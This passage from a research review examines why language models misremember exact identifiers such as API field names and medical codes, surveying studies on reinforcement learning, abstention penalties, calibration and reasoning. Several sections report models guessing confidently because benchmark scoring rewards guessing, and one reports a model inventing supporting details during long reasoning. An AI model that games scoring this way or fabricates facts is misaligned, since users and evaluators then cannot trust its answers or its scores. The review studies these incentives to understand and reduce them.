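| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% | 36.9% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% | 34.1% | 25.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers changed these scores by less than three points. Reinforcement learning could not have taught the models the tested facts, so it must have changed how they answered. Some of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer to give, although the models also improved on other sets of questions.

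Training helped most with answers the model had already produced occasionally. Yang and colleagues took the questions each model had got wrong and sampled 128 answers to each before training. When 9 to 16 of the 128 were right, training corrected about 52% of the errors. When none was right, it still corrected 6 to 13%. The untrained models could produce most of the same answers in 256 attempts, which suggests that training mainly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce.

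The results are less encouraging for specification details. Training brought no real improvement on SimpleQA, a harder set of questions where the models started at about 4 to 5% accuracy. Small models start even lower on many arbitrary codes. Most of the gain also disappeared when the reward required an exact match, because the models then received too few rewards to learn from. That problem might be smaller for field names, because they have no acceptable paraphrases that an exact match would reject. But a model that almost never writes the right code would still get hardly any rewards.

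Training can also make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. The model's share of exact matches on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, rose slightly. When the researchers gave the model the same TriviaQA questions in both written-answer and multiple-choice form, its written answers again got much worse, while its multiple-choice results hardly changed.

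Most of this large apparent loss of recall came from the format or length of the answers. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning, and 77% of the new answers had failed for one of these reasons. For example, the model might begin with the right name and then add an explanation, as its medical training had taught it to do. Four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers.

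So the drop from 65% to 44% greatly overstates how many facts the model could no longer recall. This matters for specifications because an explanation after a field name can break a program even if the name is right. Clearer instructions or a few lines of code could remove the explanation, but they couldn't supply a name that the model had failed to recall.

### What a test with specification details would need

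WikiProfile hardly tests exact spelling. Its answers are names, dates and other entities, and identifiers are only one of 19 types. The grading instructions allow differences in spelling, capitalisation and punctuation. In one example, "approximately 160 million" is accepted for 159.2 million iPhones. A grader following these instructions might well accept "time_zone" for "timeZone".

A version for specifications would therefore have to compare answers character by character, after removing any surrounding explanation. This would probably lower the scores for encoding as well as recall. A model may have stored only the first three characters of a billing code, and a lenient grader could treat that as having stored the whole code.

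The test would also need suitable source text. For completion, a researcher could cut off a documentation page just before the required string, but only if the string hadn't already appeared. Google's page for calendars, for instance, would be unsuitable after the first mention of "summary". Lists of codes are also a problem because neighbouring entries may have similar numbers. Where a file gives each code before its term, the completion task can test only whether the model recalls the term from the code.

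A model may guess a meaningful identifier correctly without having stored it. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by testing the model on a specification published after its training ended. If the model correctly completed 40% of the names in the new document, a score of 50% on an older one would be weak evidence of storage.

Arbitrary codes make this check much easier. A model that guessed 256 different valid codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology would include the right one only about 1.4% of the time. On a general-knowledge question, 256 attempts may well cover most of the plausible answers. Codes would also make the first-token method more precise, but the clue would have to include some digits, because every code starts with "HP:". Researchers could then count the valid codes that begin with those digits and calculate the chance of guessing the rest.

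The recall questions would have to specify the service and the version, since "title" was once the correct field name for a Google Calendar event. Some should ask in plain words for the string, and others should require it in a program, where users often need it. The reverse questions would need different grading, because there are many correct ways to explain what "summary" contains, while "tremor" is a short answer to what HP:0001337 means. To avoid the imbalance in WikiProfile, the researchers should require the same number of passes for encoding and recall, and report the reverse questions separately.

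Finally, the details should range from very common to very rare. GPT-4o's low accuracy on phenotype codes is the best evidence against applying the WikiProfile results to every specification detail. If a model could complete the original entries for most of the codes it got wrong, that would be strong evidence of a recall problem. If it couldn't, the codes might still be stored, but too weakly for the test to detect. Some of the facts that reinforcement learning recovered seem to have been stored that weakly.

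## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

A model that can't produce a code, either because it never learned the code or because it can't retrieve it, could answer "I don't know", but it usually writes a wrong code instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this to two causes. The first is *pretraining*, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. This stage makes errors unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern. The second is that most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

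Their first example is Kalai's birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give the date in the form DD-MM, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A birthday in this form is much like an arbitrary identifier, because it has a fixed format and nobody can work it out from the person's name.

### Why pretraining leads to errors

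The argument starts from a simpler task than writing a right answer, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. Suppose a researcher mixes valid strings from the training text with an equal number of random errors and uses the model to sort them. The model accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

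writing errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − |V| / |E| − δ

where both kinds of error are rates and |V| is the number of valid strings. The last term, δ, compares the model with its training text. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it accepts and the share of the text that those strings make up.

Suppose a model knows the format of phenotype codes but not which one means tremor. It gives all ten million seven-digit codes the same probability, just below the threshold, and so rejects every one. Rejection is correct for the random errors but wrong for the valid strings, so the model's sorting error is 1/2. The last two terms of the formula are almost zero, so it gives a writing error of nearly 100%, as expected for a random guess.

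A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. But training text rarely has that sentence where a code belongs, so this model would predict the text badly and its δ would be close to 1. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A small δ is a weak form of *calibration*, which means that answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. A calibrated model abstains only about as often as abstentions appear in its training text.

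### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears in no other example. Kalai and Vempala derived the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extended it to questions and abstentions.

Imagine reading 1,000 forum posts that each give the code for one symptom. In 200 of them, the code is one that no other post mentions. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further posts will then concern a symptom that has not come up yet. The singletons aren't necessarily the facts that a model gets wrong. They indicate how many other facts are missing from the text altogether, and a calibrated model will make up answers for those. With N training examples, it is at least 99% certain that

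error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

The third term is an allowance for chance. With a million examples it is about 0.12, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 8%. With 20,000 examples, roughly the number of times that phenotype codes appear in PubMed Central, it is 0.67, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the singleton rate is above about 67%. The singleton rate may still be a good estimate of the error rate, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

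The result also fits some specification details better than others. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the original proof assumes that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, or at least that none exceeds the average likelihood by more than a fixed factor. This is roughly right for phenotype codes but wrong for field names, since "timeZone" is a far better guess than "zoneTime". A model can use naming conventions to get some unseen names right, so its error rate on meaningful identifiers may be lower than the singleton rate.

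Errors can also be much more common than the singleton rate suggests. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models often invent references to books and articles, although most real references appear many times. They suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. The same may be true of the rarer phenotype codes, since public files list them all.

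All of this concerns pretrained models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, which makes it more useful but less calibrated in the sense above. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable.

### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. A model that is 10% sure of a code scores 0.1 points on average by writing it and none by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors.

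One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores models on whether their fixes for real software problems pass a set of tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same point about HumanEval, an older programming benchmark.

Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
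| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead once the instruction was added, so the original ranking measured willingness to guess more than knowledge.

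These results don't show that the scoring caused o4-mini to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring causes guessing indirectly, because developers choose their data, methods and final models partly by benchmark scores. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes a more direct route, in which some benchmarks are also used for training. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rewards only responses with the right number. Both arguments are plausible, but a proper test would train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess.

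### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty and stating it in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from giving it. This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows the expected score at three levels of confidence.

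| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% sure that a new calendar's name goes in "summary" should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.75. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.

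In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA. Stating the penalty in the prompt helped. When the penalty was 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 per question. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Current incentives can't fully explain this, because the prompt gave the models a clear reason to abstain. Either the models kept guessing out of habit despite the instruction, or they overestimated their chances of being right.

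The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. With a stated penalty of 1, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Why code leaves little room for doubt

In prose, a model can write that a field is "probably" called "summary", but a program has to contain a definite name. In Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, Joseph Spracklen, who led the 2024 study of invented packages, says that models "pin themselves in a corner". A model writes one token at a time, and the tokens it has already written may leave no continuation that forms a real package name. It then has to invent one to finish the command. Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, attributes such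 inventions to training, saying in the same article that models "are trained to always say something".

In most programming languages, a model could add a comment such as "check this name" next to a name it doubts, but the format of the calendar request doesn't allow comments. A test that runs the program ignores comments anyway, so a warning beside a wrong name gets no credit. In WAPIIBench, where the model continues a program from the middle of a line, abstaining is equivalent to failing. The closed-book scores from such tests therefore include many answers that the model might have withheld if it could.

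Refusing the whole task is often a poor alternative to guessing. Suppose a request needs three names and the model is 90% sure of each, independently. Its chance of getting all three right is 0.9³, or about 73%. If the model answers only when it is at least 75% confident, it should give each name when asked for them one by one, but decline to write the request. A programmer would usually prefer the complete request with the least certain name marked.

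The right threshold also depends on what happens after an error. A wrong guess does little harm if the server rejects the faulty request at once, but a much higher threshold makes sense if the software silently ignores the mistake. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm varies in this way, which is why they want the prompt to state it.

### Whether models know that they are unsure

A penalty can only help if a model is less confident when it is wrong. GPT-5-mini meets this condition fairly well for general facts. It was right on 43% of the SimpleQA questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered nearly all the rest, and the change in its score implies that only about 9% of these extra answers were right.

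The evidence for code is much less encouraging. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They calculated 17 measures of uncertainty for each generated program. They scored each measure by the chance that it was higher for a program that failed its tests than for one that passed, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best measure for each model and benchmark scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and no measure was best in every case.

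BigCodeBench is the most relevant of the benchmarks because its tasks call functions from 139 libraries, so exact names matter. Code Llama gave the tokens in its failing programs an average probability of 0.956, compared with 0.943 in its passing ones. Qwen2.5-Coder also gave higher average probability to the tokens in its failing programs. For both models, none of the programs in the most confident tenth passed.

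This may be weak evidence about confidence in names. The two models passed only 6.5% and 8.2% of the tasks, so many programs probably failed for other reasons. Most tokens in a program are also routine, so one doubtful field name hardly changes the average. Rathnasuriya and Yang looked separately at the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program, which didn't reliably identify failures either, but they didn't analyze names on their own.

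They also compared two models before and after *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests. OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and it became no better at telling them from passing ones. This is what one would expect if later training rewards confident answers. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failing programs, but its confidence became a slightly better indicator of whether a program would pass. Prompts that invited the models to abstain didn't reliably make them abstain when their programs were wrong.

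*Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (2026) comes closer to examining single names, reporting that a measure of uncertainty specific to each API helps flag wrongly chosen APIs. However, the test had only 26 tasks per model, and it didn't test memory because a search system supplied the candidates.

The results on package names are mixed. Most of the models that Spracklen's team tested could usually recognise an invented name, but many invented names recurred every time the researchers repeated the prompt. A model that repeats a wrong name so consistently is not really guessing. A penalty for wrong answers would do little to prevent that error unless the model had some other sign that the name was doubtful.

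### How current models do when wrong answers cost points

AA-Omniscience is the best-known current test that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 closed-book questions in six fields, one of which is software engineering. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

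which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5, multiplied by 100. Partly correct answers count as zero, like abstentions.

Some of the software questions ask for specification details. One asks which option of CPython, the standard version of Python, has the same effect as setting "PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX". Another asks which version of the NumPy library introduced a certain feature. The right answer is "1.5.0", and the grading instructions treat "1.5" as wrong.

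The best models' scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, listed a top score of 33 in spring 2026 and 44 in September. By 1 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. The table's shares of wrong answers and Gemini 4 Carbon's share of right answers were calculated from the published figures.

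| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers of any model, but Gemini 4 Carbon won because it gave far fewer wrong ones. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon would lead by much more, about 45 points to 2. Its result shows that a model can answer many questions correctly and still abstain on most of those it can't, which supports OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are avoidable.

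It is unclear how far this extends to specification details. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best software score in the original test, but Artificial Analysis now shows the software results only as charts of relative scores. Each question also covers a single fact and comes with an invitation to abstain, which a model completing a half-written program does not get.

### What abstaining can't fix

The main objection to this view is that it explains why a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but mostly doesn't explain why the model lacks the right one. If GPT-4o had abstained on every phenotype code it got wrong, it would have made no errors, but its users would still have lacked 91% of the codes. The singleton argument does account for facts that were missing from the training text, but that is a version of the view that the model never learned them. It doesn't explain why a model can't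 retrieve facts it has stored.

Models that abstain too often also decline questions they should answer. *Know2Guess* (2026) tests models on some questions that they should answer and others where they should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Llama 3 8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. Qwen3.5-9B had the best result, abstaining on 92% of the questions where it should have and about 6% of the answerable ones. Even so, it got only 48% of the answerable questions right.

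A model that often abstains is not necessarily reliable when it does answer. In Churilov's test, GPT-5.4-mini often declined or gave no usable code, but it still had the highest rate of invented names.

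## Whether reasoning helps a model remember

Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. Thinking before answering might supply it. Thinking clearly helps with mathematics, where the model can build on each step. But a one-step fact, such as the year someone entered a hall of fame, has no intermediate steps to work through. If recall and reasoning were entirely separate abilities, thinking shouldn't help with such a fact.

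Reasoning usually helps a model recall general facts. Calderon and colleagues found the largest gains where direct recall was weakest. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced three open models to skip their thinking, and accuracy on two sets of trivia and search questions fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points. On TriviaQA, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 60% to 45%. Its score on competition mathematics fell much further, from 81% to 26%.

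### The same model with thinking on and off

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this effect. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so it has the same facts stored in both.

The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds simple questions from templates. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode and calculated *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the usual estimate is

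pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that gets 2 of 100 answers right has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@10 of about 19%. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

The measure helps separate two ways thinking could improve accuracy. If thinking only made the model more likely to give correct answers it already gave fairly often, pass@1 would rise but pass@100 would hardly change. If thinking brought out correct answers that the model almost never gave otherwise, pass@100 would rise too.

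Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. Thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets a model recall stored facts that it otherwise can't.

More varied guessing could explain part of this result. If thinking makes a model's answers more diverse, 100 attempts will cover more of the possible answers and be more likely to include the right one. This matters most for questions with few plausible answers, such as those that ask for a recent year. But varied guessing can't explain the whole result, because pass@1 also rose, and the researchers chose types of EntityQuestions with many possible answers.

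The gain also doesn't seem to come from breaking hard questions into steps. Some questions in SimpleQA-Verified are labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, and thinking helped no more with these than with the simple ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have improved on the labelled questions at all. Only a small minority of questions have these labels, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

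### Filler text and related facts

Thinking may help partly because it gives the model more computation. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so any text before the answer adds computation, regardless of its content. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows accuracy with a single answer. The researchers estimated the values in the last two rows from many sampled answers.

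| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler text | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only thinking that mentions facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only thinking whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

In one example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's entry into the National Inventors Hall of Fame when it answered without thinking first. When it did think, it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run, but it then gave the right year. It also gave the right year after filler text of similar length.

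The filler might have worked only because the model performs better in its thinking mode, perhaps because it saw more examples of that mode in training. To test this, the researchers kept thinking on but used the filler sentence only once. The long filler did better than the single sentence, which shows that length matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit grew only up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

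The content of the thinking also matters. Gekhman and colleagues had a language model list the facts in each piece of thinking. They removed facts that repeated the question and any statement that linked an answer to the question. Then they gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either in the prompt with thinking off or in place of its thinking. Both versions worked better than filler text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the list worked as well as full thinking, with far less text.

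The researchers call this effect *factual priming*, by analogy with the way one idea brings related ideas to mind. For example, with thinking off, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings, and the list still led it to the right answer after the researchers removed the statement about the tenth. When given filler instead of the list, the model named the seventh king. This example doesn't test recall alone, though, because the first nine names in a sequence narrow down the tenth.

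The researchers attribute most of the benefit of thinking to recalled facts, but that conclusion concerns pass@k over many answers. In the table's single-answer results, filler alone gave about three-quarters of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA-Verified and almost nine-tenths on EntityQuestions, although some of that may come from the thinking mode itself. A user who asks once may therefore benefit mainly from the extra computation, while the recalled facts matter more for answers that the model rarely gives.

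A correct answer that appears once in 100 attempts is also of little use unless someone can recognise it. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) sampled up to 15 answers per question from five models and took the most common one. This hardly changed accuracy for most of the models, but it reduced wrong answers, mainly because the models more often ended up abstaining.

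### Invented facts in the thinking

Facts that a model recalls while thinking can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in the same model's thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26% of the time when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%.

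Hard questions could produce both invented facts and wrong answers without one causing the other, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers after flawed thinking against the share after correct thinking. A slope of 1 would mean no difference, and the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from the difficulty of the questions. The remaining difference may be partly noise, since each share could rest on as few as ten answers, and random error on the horizontal axis lowers the fitted slope.

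Keeping only the thinking with correct facts would raise accuracy by about three points, as the table shows. But someone who can check each fact on the web can usually look up the answer too. The researchers suggest using such checks in training instead, by rewarding a model for thinking that contains correct facts.

Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with a simpler reward, based on the final answer and its format. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 60% to 70%, but on the much harder SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. Often the model just reached the right answer sooner, without noticeably better thinking. Yang and colleagues found similar gains in models that they trained to answer without any thinking, so the gains from such training may not come from better thinking.

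### When longer thinking stops helping

Zhao and colleagues provide the main evidence against relying on thinking to recall facts. They tested 14 models on SimpleQA, on questions like those people type into search engines, and on questions that combine several facts. For most models, longer thinking didn't reliably improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much thinking at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

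Wrong answers often became more common when models thought for longer. On SimpleQA, they rose by over 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer after shorter thinking. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it thought for longer, but 93% of that improvement came from declining to answer. Longer thinking mainly changed whether the models answered rather than what they could recall.

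In one example, gpt-oss-20b declined to give the year in which a researcher received an award after thinking briefly. With more thinking, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, and cited supporting details it had made up. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. They also found that wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through long thinking, compared with 46% for short thinking. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the long thinking was over eight times as long, so the wrong answers may have appeared after more words.

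Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared long thinking with short, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues also tested models with thinking turned off, or to its minimum for the GPT models, and found that thinking helped most models. The table shows their results on SimpleQA. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out abstentions.

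| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Right among answers given, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 8% → 9% |

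With an average of fewer than 500 tokens of thinking, GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is hard to explain without better recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave more right answers, but mostly because it abstained less. The answers it gave were hardly more reliable, so it may have been able to produce many of the new right answers without thinking but abstained instead. Gekhman and colleagues report only right answers, so some of their gains for this model could also come from less abstention.

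The two smaller Qwen3 models gained nothing, but Gekhman and colleagues found a large benefit for Qwen3-32B. The larger model may have stored more facts, and the largest benefits appeared only over many attempts. The two studies suggest that a few hundred tokens of thinking can help a model recall what it has stored, and that much longer thinking does little except make the model more likely to attempt an answer.

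### Models trained to reason

Thinking while answering a question is different from having been trained to reason, and the evidence on the effects of that training is mixed. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares pairs of models such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, where the second had large-scale training in reasoning. The reasoning models hallucinated much more often on three benchmarks. However, the models in each pair differ in more than whether they think, so the comparison can't show that thinking itself caused the errors.

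*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less, while models that had only one of these stages tended to hallucinate more. But a later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites research in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucinations even after training on worked examples. It also cites evidence that such training makes models less likely to abstain, which matches what Zhao and colleagues found with longer thinking.

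*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models invented more about these things than other models did, although they did better when asked directly whether something existed. More reasoning didn't increase how much models invented, and gpt-oss-20b invented less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. But at the medium and high settings its reasoning often exceeded the length limit, which makes the comparison less reliable.

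### A limit on what thinking can recover

Zhao and colleagues also prove that thinking can't recover a fact that the model never stored. They consider facts for which every possible answer is equally likely and no other fact gives a clue, which is close to the definition of an arbitrary identifier. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model and R its response after any amount of thinking. Then

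I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the number of bits that Y reveals about X. The thinking comes entirely from the model, so it can't reveal more about the answer than the model's parameters do.

If there are m possible answers and I(A; M) is measured in bits, it follows that

error rate ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

For the 18,988 phenotype codes that Hier and colleagues tested, log₂ m is about 14.2. A model that had stored nothing about a code would be wrong at least 93% of the time, however long it reasoned. This bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong even more often. To be right 90% of the time, a model would need to store at least 11.8 bits about the code.

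The theorem is consistent with the gains that Gekhman and colleagues found, because a model may store enough about an answer yet fail to produce it directly. It also explains why thinking is more useful when new information is available. With a search tool, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on difficult research questions from 41% to 53%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

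### Evidence from inside models

Even if reasoning can help recall, the two abilities could depend on different parts of a model. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this by editing the parameters of OLMo 2 7B, an open model.

Some changes to a model's parameters affect its predictions much more than others. Using about 20 million tokens of text, the researchers estimated how sensitive the predictions were to changes in different directions, where a direction is a particular combination of parameters. The average effect is large for directions that many texts rely on and small for those that serve only a few memorised passages, because most texts don't use them. The researchers removed directions of low average sensitivity from three layers of the model and measured how much of its original score it kept on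 each kind of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell clearly more on closed-book recall than on answering from a text, which supports treating memory failures and reasoning failures as different problems. Recall of rare facts seemed to fall most. The model lost 78% of its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives, while its accuracy on common facts, such as countries' largest cities, changed by only a few points.

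Mathematics does not fit a simple division between memory and reasoning. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised such sums, or that exact calculation relies on similarly specialised directions. The experiment covers only one fairly small model, and most closed-book recall survived the edit, so it shows at most a partial separation between memory and reasoning.

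Reasoning can help a model remember details even if recall and reasoning rely on partly separate mechanisms. The text a model generates while reasoning becomes part of its input and can trigger a memory that the question alone did not.

Models also have internal signals of whether they recognise an entity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes "known" features, which activate almost only for entities the model can recall facts about, and "unknown" features, which activate almost only for entities it can't. When the researchers strengthened a "known" feature during a question about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent an answer.

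Such a signal could mislead a model about specification details. The word "tremor" is common in medical papers, but its code is rare in them. If a model answers based on whether it recognises the term, it may confidently write a code for tremor without having learned the correct one. Nobody seems to have tested this with codes.

### Exact strings

Some codes contain clues that a model can reason from. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared eight pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained to reason. In one test, the models chose a medical code's description from several options. DeepSeek-V3 got 54% right, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, got 78%.

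Much of the difference came from working through the structure of the codes. The code 57.95 in ICD-9-CM means replacing a urinary catheter. A reasoning model can start from the chapter, move to the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then look for the procedure. DeepSeek-V3's score rose to 72% when it was prompted to follow this hierarchy, so it had evidently stored useful information that it didn't use when it answered directly. But the test lists the options, and knowing the right group may be enough to eliminate the wrong descriptions, so the result doesn't show that thinking would help a model write "57.95" from memory.

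A more direct test found no such benefit. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) gave models 2,024 short German descriptions of tumours and asked for the ICD-10 codes. Without thinking, three Qwen3 models got between 7% and 17% of the codes exactly right. Thinking didn't improve these scores, although it sometimes helped with the broader three-character category. It also took over 100 times as long.

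Training on public lists of codes and descriptions raised the same models' exact scores to between 43% and 49%. Adding examples to the prompt changed the scores of the models in the study by only a few points, so an unfamiliar answer format was probably not the main problem. The models seem not to have learned many of the codes, and thinking could not supply them. Incomplete descriptions also lowered scores. The researchers judged that only about 70% of a sample of descriptions contained enough detail to determine the full code.

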